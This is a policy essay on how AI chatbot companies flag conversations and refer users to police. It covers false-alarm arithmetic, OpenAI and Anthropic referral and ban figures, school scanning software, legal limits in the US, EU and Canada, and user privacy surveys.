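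The same result can be worked out using odds. Before any flag, the odds that a user is a planner are about one to a million. The detector is 900 times as likely to flag a planner as it is to flag anyone else, so a flag multiplies the odds by 900. Reviewers are 80 times as likely to uphold a true flag as a false one, which multiplies the odds by another 80. The odds that a referred user is a planner are therefore about 72,000 to a million, a probability of about 7%. For a referral to be more likely right than wrong, the combined multiplier from the two stages would have to be about fourteen times larger.

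### What the example assumes

The result depends heavily on what share of users are planning an attack, which nobody knows. If it were one in 100,000, about 42% of the referrals would be right, but if it were one in ten million, fewer than 1% would be.

The example may also overestimate how well reviewers catch false flags. They read the same words that caused the detector's errors, and the false flags that reach them are the ones that look dangerous. If they upheld 5% of the false flags instead of 1%, only 1.4% of the referrals would be right.

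Reviewing a million flags a year at five minutes each would take more than 83,000 hours, or about fifty people working full time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to read through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. Hurried reviewers would probably make more errors of both kinds, clearing people who are planning harm and reporting novelists who are not.

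Finally, in the example, a referral counts as right only if the user was planning an attack. The police may also want to hear about someone who makes illegal threats without planning to carry them out. More referrals would be right by that standard, because presumably many more people make such threats than plan attacks.

### Choosing a threshold

The company decides how high a classifier's score must be to trigger a flag. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more attackers. The table extends the invented example, with the same reviewers in every row.

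| Threshold | Planners the detector catches | Others it wrongly flags | Planners reported | Others reported | Referrals that are right | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 98% | 1% | 784 | 100,000 | 0.8% | 216 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 720 | 10,000 | 7% | 280 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | 480 | 1,000 | 32% | 520 |

Moving from the loose threshold to the middle one would mean missing 64 more planners but would avoid referring 90,000 harmless people, or about 1,400 for each extra planner missed. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one would avoid only about 38 such referrals for each extra planner missed. The first change seems easy to justify, but the second is much harder because many people would accept 38 pointless police visits to prevent one massacre. However, referring a planner wouldn't always prevent a massacre, since some planners would never have acted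 and some visits would fail to stop those who would.

OpenAI's process must differ a lot from the one in the middle row. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would make a little over 800 referrals a year, compared with nearly 11,000 in the example. The lower number could mean that OpenAI makes far fewer mistakes than the invented company, or that it misses most of the planners.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

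OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and Rijo notes that it supports this with links to two news stories. One is about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and ordered him to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation.

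The other story is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, possibly the same one described in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed from *USA Today*. In that report, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and also harassed her by phone and text. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges under a deal that gave him eight years' probation and no felony conviction. Few referrals will be confirmed more clearly, but the charges concerned stalking and threats, so the plea doesn't establish that he would have killed her.

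In the Florida case, too, the police received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Police may need those replies to tell a true alert from a false one. If ChatGPT had asked the novelist how her villain would get past the guards, her answer would look like a plan to anyone who couldn't see the question.

OpenAI chose these two stories from more than 200 referrals, so they are weak evidence of how the rest turned out. It has promised "relevant data" in its first safety report but has not listed the figures it will publish.

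Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans but not how many users it refers to the police. The two referrals that became public, concerning the San Francisco man who said he was joking and the Florida woman whom prosecutors charged, are too few to give an error rate. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans.

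The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6% while bans increased almost eightfold. It had been 4.2% in late 2024, based on the 1,500 reversals from 36,000 appeals that Anthropic (2025) reported for that period. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become more willing to give banned users a second chance.

Few people appeal, so neither percentage is the error rate for all bans. Appeals have equaled 3% to 5% of bans in each half-year since mid-2024. The share was highest in early 2025, when Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) recorded 35,000 appeals and 690,000 bans. If 10.6% of all bans in early 2026 were wrong, Anthropic wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is probably far too high, because a spammer with a thousand accounts has little reason to appeal. Reversals come to about 0.4% of bans, which is probably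 too low an estimate of the error rate.

These bans are also a poor guide to threats of violence. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists other reasons for a ban, such as opening an account from a country where Claude isn't available. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no figures for bans or appeals, though it counts government requests for data and reports of child abuse material.

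### Software that scans pupils' writing

Error figures are easier to get from schools, because journalists can request public records. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, describes an Associated Press analysis of alerts that the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received from Gaggle, which scans what pupils write on school accounts. The district received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues.

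Homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms, or about one alert in six. Homework is probably the closest thing in these records to the novelist's chapters. Gaggle also flagged a student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health", and it wrongly flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

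Even so, slightly more than a third of the alerts were right, by the officials' judgement, compared with 7% of the referrals in the invented example. The base rate probably explains much of the difference, because school software also looks for signs of self-harm and bullying, which are far more common than planned attacks. School staff can also talk to the pupil and her teachers, while OpenAI's reviewers have only the novelist's account to judge from.

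Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If so, they could reasonably put up with several hundred false alarms. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. That indicates how seriously the authorities took the alerts, but not how many were right. A lawyer told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

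The harm from a mistaken alert depends on how adults respond to it. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

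Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence to the police. In the invented example, human review removes 99% of the false alarms. Most of that benefit is lost when staff must report every threat immediately, because they have no time to find out whether the writer meant the threat.

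### Reports of child abuse images

The largest body of evidence on automated reports concerns images of child sexual abuse. In 2024, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children forwarded 205,728 of these reports to Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). The BKA found 106,353 of them, or 52%, criminally relevant under German law, according to its joint release with the interior ministry and the government's commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025).

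The share was similar a year earlier. The BKA received 180,287 reports in 2023, and a Bundestag paper (2025) puts the number of relevant ones at 89,336, or just under 50%.

A picture may break American law or a company's rules without breaking German law, so it doesn't follow that companies are mistaken half the time. A relevant report also doesn't mean that the user is guilty. heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes the head of the BKA as saying that the office passed about 16,000 cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities. That is 8% of the number of reports, but several reports can concern one case. OpenAI warns that it may send more than one report about the same user or file.

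Chatbot companies now send many of these reports. OpenAI made 126,597 in the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per month as its referrals for violence in the third quarter. Anthropic made 15,079. Neither company publishes how many the police found relevant.

Detecting abuse images should be much easier than detecting a planned attack. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which only has to recognise known files, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images. Hash matching can't help a company decide whether the novelist means to attack a concert. Possessing an illegal image is also a crime in itself, so the police don't have to predict what the user will do.

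New images are a better comparison, because their meaning can depend on why somebody took them. Kashmir Hill described the best-known mistake in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (*The New York Times*, August 2022). In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his son's swollen genitals for a doctor to see before a video appointment. His phone copied the pictures to Google, whose software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him.

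The police obtained his searches, location history, messages and photos from Google and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore his account. He lost his email, family photos and phone number, which Google also provided, so the investigator had trouble reaching him.

The software had correctly recognised a naked child but not the reason for the picture. A classifier could make the same kind of mistake with the novelist, recognising a question about smuggling weapons but not her reason for asking it. If Anthropic banned her, she could at least recover her chapters, because it lets most banned users log in to export their data.

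### What a wrong flag can do later

In the invented example, reviewers clear about 990,000 harmless people. If the company then deletes each chat, the false alert does most of them little harm beyond letting a stranger read what they wrote. A closed loop matters to them because the company may instead keep the chat or use it for something else.

Stored flags have leaked before. *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that The Seattle Times and Associated Press inadvertently got access to almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents when they asked a school district in Washington State for records about its monitoring software. The documents had no password, so anyone with the link could read them.

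Schools have also reused ordinary records to cast suspicion on pupils. Brookings' *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* describes a Florida district that shared grades and attendance data with the police, who used them to list "potential future criminals". The school board ended the arrangement after 30 organisations campaigned against it.

A stored flag could also mislead the next reviewer. Suppose the detector flags the novelist in March and again in May because of the same thriller. The second flag adds almost no evidence, so the chance that she is a planner stays at about one in 1,100. A reviewer who treated the flags as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 900 twice and put the chance at 45%. Reviewers at AI companies may make this mistake, but that is a hypothesis.

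Using her chat for general training could expose it to more strangers. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. It is unclear whether the prompts they read include flagged chats. Harm through advertising is an untested hypothesis.

### Can wrong labels repeat the mistake?

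A wrong flag might also harm other users. Suppose reviewers wrongly uphold the flag on the novelist's chat, and the company trains its classifier on that chat as an example of a planned attack. The classifier may then become more likely to flag other thriller writers. If reviewers uphold some of those flags too, the company gets more mislabeled chats to train on.

Researchers have found parts of this process in other systems. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues studied collections of tweets that people had labelled for offensive language. The labels were biased against tweets in African American English, and classifiers trained on them learned the bias. These classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by other people.

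In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign and colleagues used a mathematical model and simulations to study software that sends officers to the district where it predicts the most crime, then learns from the crimes they find there. Because officers find crime mainly where they look, the software can keep sending them to the same district regardless of the true crime rates.

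However, classifiers can tolerate many random errors in their training data. Rolnick and colleagues, in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), trained a model to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one, and it still got more than 90% right. Random errors mostly cancel out because they don't favour any one wrong answer. Mistakes about novelists would be more like the ones Sap and colleagues found, because they would all push the classifier toward the same error. Nobody seems to have published a test of this with a classifier for planned violence, so the loop remains a hypothesis for chatbots.

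The invented example suggests that the loop, if it exists, would start with the flags that reviewers uphold, because 93% of them concern people who are planning nothing. If a company trained its classifier on all of these flags as examples of planners, most of those examples would be wrong. The dismissed flags are much more reliable, since only 180 of about 990,000 concern planners. The company should therefore train mainly on dismissed flags, and wait for the result of a police investigation before treating an upheld flag as a real plan.

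This is awkward for a closed loop, because the people reviewers cleared also have the best claim to have their chats left alone. But if the company asked their permission and only 1% agreed, it would still have almost 10,000 false alarms from real chats to learn from.

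## How reporting of intent can widen surveillance, and what the law allows

A ban on using the novelist's chat for training or advertising doesn't stop a company from sending it to the police. A referral can also do her more harm than either of those uses, because the police can search her home.

Civil liberties groups worry about function creep, the gradual spread of a system to purposes beyond the one that justified it. A company that begins by reporting people who are about to kill someone might lower its threshold and end up reporting people who merely sound angry, or it might start reporting other kinds of behaviour. The police could demand the flags it has stored, and a government could turn its voluntary scanning into a legal duty.

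### Lower thresholds

Each tragedy gives companies a reason to lower their threshold for referrals, and very little pushes the other way.

OpenAI's record partly fits this pattern. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it promised to strengthen its referral criteria, but it had probably already made them more flexible before the shooting. Figures are available for only one quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether referrals have risen.

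Anthropic's privacy policy is weaker evidence of widening surveillance than it looks, because earlier versions already let the company disclose personal data if it decided this was necessary to protect anyone's health or safety. The version that took effect in July 2026 has "good-faith" wording on disclosures, and Anthropic told users that it had "added clarity around when data may be shared with third parties". The San Francisco and Florida referrals came after that change, but the older text would have allowed both. "Good faith" is a weak limit, since it requires only that the company honestly believe what it says, but the earlier wording was no stricter.

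Banks have a longer history of reporting their customers. American banks must file a report when they suspect that a transaction involves a crime. They can be fined for missing one, and the law protects them from lawsuits by customers they report, so they have good reason to report when in doubt. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network counted about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 study of large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports. That figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because the group wants lighter rules and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. AI companies facing lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge are gaining a similar reason to report when in doubt.

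Thresholds can also rise. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, changed its software's settings after officials saw how many alerts were false. They could do this because they found out what each alert was about, whereas a chatbot company may never hear what happened after it called the police.

### More subjects and more services

OpenAI's notices to parents first covered a teenager's own safety. They now also cover violence, and OpenAI plans to add eating disorders. In 2024, Congress widened the duty to report child sexual abuse material to include child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. Each of these additions is easy to defend. Function creep usually happens this way, because people compare a new category with the last one rather than with the system's original purpose.

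Canada's Bill C-34 may cover more services by the time it becomes law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the responsible minister, Marc Miller, is interested in adding large gaming platforms such as Roblox. Under section 59 of the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), such services would have to disclose how they decide whether to call the police, as chatbots would under section 58.

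This kind of growth is still a prediction for chatbot referrals. Apart from those about child abuse material, the public cases all involve alleged threats to kill or seriously hurt someone. Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic reports users for discussing drugs or planning a protest.

### Stored flags and warrants

In October 2025, Thomas Brewster reported in *Forbes* on what he described as the first known federal warrant to identify an OpenAI user from prompts. Homeland Security agents were investigating the suspected administrator of child abuse sites on the dark web. The suspect told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character. The agents used the warrant to seek information about the account behind the prompts, and OpenAI provided some data. They seem to have identified him mainly from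 what he had said about himself.

The prompts were harmless, so no flag was involved. The case shows that police can use an ordinary chat to find its author, and that keeping dangerous chats in a special store wouldn't protect ordinary ones. But the search was fairly narrow, because the agents already had a suspect and wanted the account of the one person who had typed those words.

In a reverse search, police start with particular words and ask a company for everyone who used them. After a house fire killed five people in Denver in 2020, police got a warrant for information about people who had searched Google for the address in the 15 days before the fire. In 2023, Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not endorse such searches in general. Police investigating an attack on a concert hall could similarly ask OpenAI which users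 had asked about the hall's bag checks.

Stored flags would make this much easier because the company would already have sorted the accounts. Police could seek a warrant for every account in one city that a classifier had flagged for planning an attack. The novelist would be on that list even if a reviewer had cleared her within minutes. No warrant for safety flags is publicly known.

Banning training on flagged chats would help a little by reducing the number of copies. Removing a user's ID from a training copy would not help much. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's July 2026 policy still allows it to restore the ID, so the company could hardly tell a court that it was unable to find the user.

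### From voluntary to compulsory scanning

Governments do try to make scanning compulsory. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to scan private messages for child abuse material. After more than three years of opposition, the member states' governments agreed in November 2025 on a position for negotiations with the European Parliament that left out compulsory scanning. So there is a real danger that voluntary scanning will become compulsory, but critics can block the change. In this case they had unusually strong allies, because compulsory scanning would have threatened encryption, which businesses and governments also rely on. The encryption argument applies less to chatbot conversations, because they usually reach the company in a form it can read.

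### When an American company may call the police

The main American law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids the services it covers to disclose the contents of their users' communications, but it has an exception for emergencies. A company may give the police a chat if all of the following are true:

- it believes in good faith that there is an emergency
- the emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury to any person
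- the emergency requires disclosure without delay
- the communications relate to the emergency

The exception allows disclosure but doesn't require it. If the police ask for a chat and the company isn't convinced, it can refuse and wait for a warrant.

It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for two kinds of service. The first lets users send or receive electronic communications, as email does. A chatbot fits this awkwardly, because the novelist is writing to the company's machine rather than to another person. The second stores or processes data for the public, as when a firm in the 1980s sent its payroll to an outside computer. A chatbot fits this better, but the Act doesn't protect the material if the provider is authorised to access it for any purpose beyond storage and processing.

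That condition matters for a closed loop because a company that trains on chats or uses them to choose advertisements has arguably authorised itself to access them for other purposes. A California appeals court reasoned this way about Snap and Meta in 2024, though the state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the case. If the same reasoning applied to chatbots, a company that used its customers' chats in these ways could give them to the police even when there was no emergency. Its own promises and other privacy laws would be the main limits.

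A ban on using the chats for training and advertising could therefore also limit what companies may disclose to police, because it would strengthen the argument that the Act covers the chats. Legislators should not rely on this effect.

 

Reading chats for safety may itself count as another purpose, and a company can argue that users consented to disclosure when they accepted its privacy policy.

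### When an American company must report, or must warn

Once an American provider knows of an apparent case of child sexual abuse material, it must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible and keep the reported material for a year. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report. The law explicitly does not require providers to search for such material. No general federal law requires them to report a planned murder.

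The closest existing rule applies to therapists. In 1969, a student at the University of California told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that patient confidentiality gives way when the public is in danger, and that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

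California later limited the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Other states' rules vary, and some permit a warning but don't require one.

The duty depends on the relationship between therapist and patient, so it doesn't extend automatically to a software company. A therapist has training and meets her patients, while OpenAI's reviewers have a transcript. The best argument for extending the duty is that employees who have read someone's chats and judged him dangerous know something the victim doesn't. If courts accepted that, companies might report more people, or they might read fewer chats to know less. Because the duty is limited to identifiable victims, it also might not cover an attack on a concert audience.

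*Tarasoff* also shows that referring a threat to the police may not be enough, because the police in that case had the information and misjudged it.

### Why compulsory scanning could backfire in court

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't restrict a private company that scans chats for its own reasons. If the company gives the police what it found, the police may generally look at what the company's staff have already seen.

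The Fourth Amendment applies to a private company's searches if the company is acting as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. Some of the rules allowed testing but did not require it. The Court still applied the Fourth Amendment, because the government had removed legal barriers to the tests and made clear that it wanted them done and the results shared with it.

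A law ordering OpenAI to scan every chat for violent plans would go further than those rules. Courts could well treat the scan as a government search of millions of people without a warrant or any reason to suspect them. Judges might then exclude the chats as evidence, so the law could make some attackers harder to convict. The first prosecutions might survive, because courts sometimes admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a law later found unconstitutional.

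This explains why the child abuse law requires reports but not searches. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a federal appeals court held that AOL was not a government agent when it scanned emails for known child abuse images, partly because the law didn't require it to scan.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known images but no employee had viewed. If only software has read the novelist's chat, an officer who opens it may be carrying out a new search. A sealed system, which keeps staff out, could therefore also give her some protection from the police, except in an emergency.

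### Europe's duty to report a suspicion

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further than American law. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities, and give them "all relevant information available", when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a past, ongoing or likely crime threatening someone's life or safety. If it can't tell which country is concerned, it can inform Europol or the authorities where it is established.

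The Act's advertising ban applies only to platforms that spread information to the public, but Article 18 applies to hosting services more broadly, meaning services that store information provided by users at their request. Keeping a saved chat history plausibly fits that definition. Keeping a temporary chat only for the company's own safety checks fits less well. Whether Article 18 applies may also depend on how regulators classify chatbots as a whole.

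If Article 18 applies, OpenAI's published threshold may be too high for European users. A reviewer who believed that a man would probably attack the concert hall next spring would have to report him, even though the danger isn't imminent. Once a reviewer had cleared the novelist, there would be no suspicion left to report.

The Act also limits how far surveillance can widen. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor users, and according to its preamble, the Act gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to find possible crimes. But it isn't obvious that a company "becomes aware" of a chat that only its classifier has scanned, so a company could reduce its duty to report by having people read fewer chats.

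### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, four months after Tumbler Ridge. The bill would not require chatbot companies to report anybody to the police. Under section 58, each company would have to give a new Digital Safety Commission a plan that includes its criteria and processes, "if any", for deciding whether to notify the police about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The words "if any" apparently mean that a company could state in its plan that it has no such criteria.

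That wording is much looser than "imminent and credible". It governs only what companies must disclose about their processes, but a cautious company might treat it as the standard for referrals. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* similarly objects that companies will read the section as encouragement to hand over sensitive chats that the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to get.

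Under Section 51, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil liberties group, argues that companies can do this only by monitoring private conversations on a large scale.

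The government can point to section 12, under which nothing in the bill requires a company to search proactively for harmful content. But the bill defines "harmful content" as seven categories, including incitement to violence and terrorist material. A man who privately tells a chatbot that he will kill his neighbour may not have produced any of them, so section 12 doesn't fully answer Hannaford. A better reply is that section 51 requires detection but not a file on the user. The model has to process the message anyway, and it could interrupt the chat without storing a flag or alerting an employee.

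Section 52, the clause that most deserves attention, requires companies to take any further measures set by regulation when a user expresses such an intention. On a literal reading, these could include calling the police, so a future government might make voluntary referrals mandatory without a vote in Parliament. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for breaking the law or its regulations at $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for some offences. Parliament could rule out mandatory referrals by stating that regulations under section 52 may not require them.

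As of 5 December, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, but the bill must still pass the House and the Senate. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) notes that cabinet would then have to appoint the Commission before the Commission could begin drafting rules. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) cites a Conservative MP who told the House that the government estimates it would take 12 to 18 months or more to set up the regulator and get its first rules or guidance.

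Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has been less specific about chatbot referrals than about other questions. On 1 December he told MPs that C-34 could coexist with a Senate bill on pornography (Collins, 2026, *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill*). His views on police access are clearer from his comments on Bill C-22, a separate bill on the authorities' access to data. He wants to bring "proportionality and necessity" into that bill (Nichols, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Bill C-22 must change to protect Canadians*). When an MP asked whether access to personal data requires a judge's prior approval, Dufresne agreed that it does in criminal cases but added that administrative cases may differ (openparliament.ca). His principles would favour disclosing only what the police need in a referral, though that is an inference from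 his position on another bill.

His own role may shrink. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has noted that a further bill would move its oversight of private companies to a "Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission". That commission would then be responsible both for making companies act on danger and for protecting the people they report. It might balance the two well, but after a massacre most of the pressure would be to make companies act on danger.

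### The case for reporting more, and the case against

Victims' families argue that the Tumbler Ridge user had already lost her privacy when OpenAI's staff debated whether to call the police, because they had read her chats. In the families' view, the only question left was whether anyone who could protect the town would be told. This argument is very persuasive when trained reviewers believe that a user is dangerous. It doesn't justify a lower threshold for reporting everyone else, because most of the extra people reported would be harmless.

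Police can also argue that a chatbot company sees only text, while officers may be able to check whether the man owns a gun or has threatened somebody before. A family member may quickly tell them more than a reviewer learns in a week. An early referral also need not lead to an arrest. But the company can't control what police do with a referral, and a visit can go badly, as it did for the Tennessee girl who spent a night in a cell because of a joke. Police also keep records, so a harmless user may still have an entry against her name years later.

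Governments argue that decisions about life and death shouldn't depend on each company's private rules. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* justifies the bill partly by saying that voluntary action "has not kept pace" with online harms, and Miller cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended it before the committee. There is also a privacy argument for the government's position, because if companies have to disclose their criteria, outsiders can see when a company lowers a threshold. At present, OpenAI can change its criteria without telling anyone.

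Critics reply that the state shouldn't use a company to get what it couldn't lawfully take itself. Hannaford cites *R. v. Duarte* (1990), in which Canada's Supreme Court applied the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches to secret recordings made with the help of one party to a conversation. He also cites *R. v. Spencer* (2014), which requires police to get a warrant for an internet subscriber's details even if the provider would hand them over willingly. These cases are less decisive when a company contacts the police on its own initiative than when the police ask for the information, but a law that pressed companies to report would weaken that distinction. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) accepts that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary.

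The two sides disagree less about clear emergencies than they may seem to. The hard cases are users who seem dangerous but don't pose an imminent threat. The critics have the better argument against a general duty to report these users, because a duty backed by penalties would push companies to report anyone they couldn't confidently clear. But the families argue more convincingly that executives shouldn't be left to decide such cases.

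### Limits on referrals

The most obvious limit on reporting is an imminence test, like the one in the American emergency exception. It keeps companies from reporting people for bad thoughts, but it would probably have excluded the Tumbler Ridge user, whose chats OpenAI read eight months before the attack. One solution is for the company to call the police at once if an attack seems imminent, and to take the case to an independent reviewer or a judge if an attack seems likely but distant. The company would leave out the user's name unless the reviewer or judge agreed that the user should be identified. A delay of a day or two matters little when the danger is months away. Legislators would have to create this review process, because a company covered by the Stored Communications Act can't freely describe a user's messages to an official outside an emergency.

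Companies should also disclose as little as possible. The police need the user's identity, the relevant messages and the chatbot's replies to them, but seldom the rest of the account. If a company reports the novelist's question about the concert hall, the police don't need her chats about her divorce. Article 18, however, requires companies to provide all relevant information, which a cautious company could interpret as the whole account.

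Users should normally learn about a referral afterwards. Under Canada's current privacy law, a company that discloses personal information because of an emergency threatening someone's life, health or security must already notify the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. But the same law also lets a company report a suspected crime on its own initiative without giving notice, so a company could use that provision to avoid telling the user. A better rule would require notice in both cases, so that a novelist reported by mistake could correct the record. It would also let a judge postpone the notice while an investigation continues, so that an attacker would not learn of the referral in time to make use of it.

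Deletion limits what investigators can later obtain with a warrant, if the company deletes the text, the score and the reviewer's notes together. But the company can't delete the police's copy, so legislators would need to set a deadline for the police to erase referrals that led to no further action, with an exception for evidence that somebody needs to challenge the referral.

Published counts are easier to get. Section 58 would require companies to tell the Commission how many times they notified the police, which agencies they told and in what circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation. This would still improve on one figure for one quarter. However, the section would require companies to count only the flags that users send in as complaints, not those that classifiers raise. Unless regulations add classifier flags,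 the plans wouldn't show how many people a company had flagged and cleared.

US law requires the Attorney General to report to Congress each year on how many accounts the Justice Department received emergency disclosures from, and to summarise the basis for disclosures in investigations that closed without charges. This comes close to a count of possible false alarms, but it omits disclosures to local police, who presumably receive many of them. Extending the requirement to local police and listing chatbots separately would do much to show whether referrals are accurate.

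Somebody outside the company also has to read a sample of the cases. Bill C-34 would let the Commission give approved researchers access to companies' data, but the inventory that companies must supply for this purpose excludes what users and chatbots wrote to each other, so researchers could check the totals but not the judgements. The digital rights group OpenMedia asked for broader measures in testimony to the heritage committee. According to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*, the group wants companies to assess how their safety measures affect privacy and expression, and wants the Commission to give written reasons on the same points and to have more independence from the government.

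An outside reviewer needs the power to compel evidence. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is investigating OpenAI in connection with Tumbler Ridge, ordered the company to produce documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. OpenAI may have sound legal objections, but if a regulator has to go to court for records about eight deaths, nobody is likely to obtain records about a novelist whom the police visited by mistake.

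## What users know, want and stop saying when they may be watched

People may stop telling a chatbot about dangerous or painful thoughts if they fear that the company will reuse or report what they say. This might include novelists, attackers and people thinking about suicide. The effect is plausible, but few studies have tested it on chatbots, and the most relevant evidence is about what people searched for and read online in 2013.

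### What users understand

Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, report that 76% of their participants lacked a basic understanding of privacy risks. They surveyed only 41 people, mostly from computer science circles at a London university, and don't explain how they calculated the figure. It may simply be everyone except the 24% who took more than one precaution when using a chatbot, but people can understand a risk and do little about it. 95% of the same participants recognised at least one of three listed privacy risks. *Learning Too Much About Me*, a survey of 86 university students and staff, found them well aware that chatbots harvest data.

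For *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues questioned 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. They described ten things that could happen to a chat and asked participants whether they had heard of each one, thought it possible and found it concerning. The table shows five of the ten.

| What might happen to a chat | Had heard of it | Thought it possible | Quite or very concerned |
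|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on it | 76% | 99% | 9% |
| The company's staff read it | 40% | 91% | 25% |
| The authorities use it as evidence in a criminal investigation | 46% | 93% | 29% |
| Advertisers buy insights from it and target a sick user with remedies | 39% | 92% | 52% |
| Hackers leak it with the user's name | 52% | 94% | 63% |

Many participants also misunderstood the privacy controls. More than a third believed that opting out of training would remove what the model had already learned from their chats. About three-quarters thought that deleting their chat history would erase it immediately and permanently.

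None of the ten scenarios involved a company flagging a chat and calling the police on its own initiative, so the survey doesn't show how many users knew this could happen. Participants also answered before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which probably made more people aware of this possibility.

### Police, training or advertising?

On these figures, users mind advertising more than police access and hardly mind training. If so, a promise to keep flagged chats out of advertising would reassure many more people than a promise not to train on them.

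However, the scenarios differ in more than who gets the chat. The advertising scenario involves illness and the sale of data, while the police scenario involves a criminal investigation, which most people presumably don't expect to face. A third of participants were not at all concerned about the police scenario. The novelist might answer differently if asked about officers visiting her because of a thriller. Malki and colleagues also suspect that participants thought of training as improving an app in a general way and didn't realise that a model can memorise what they type.

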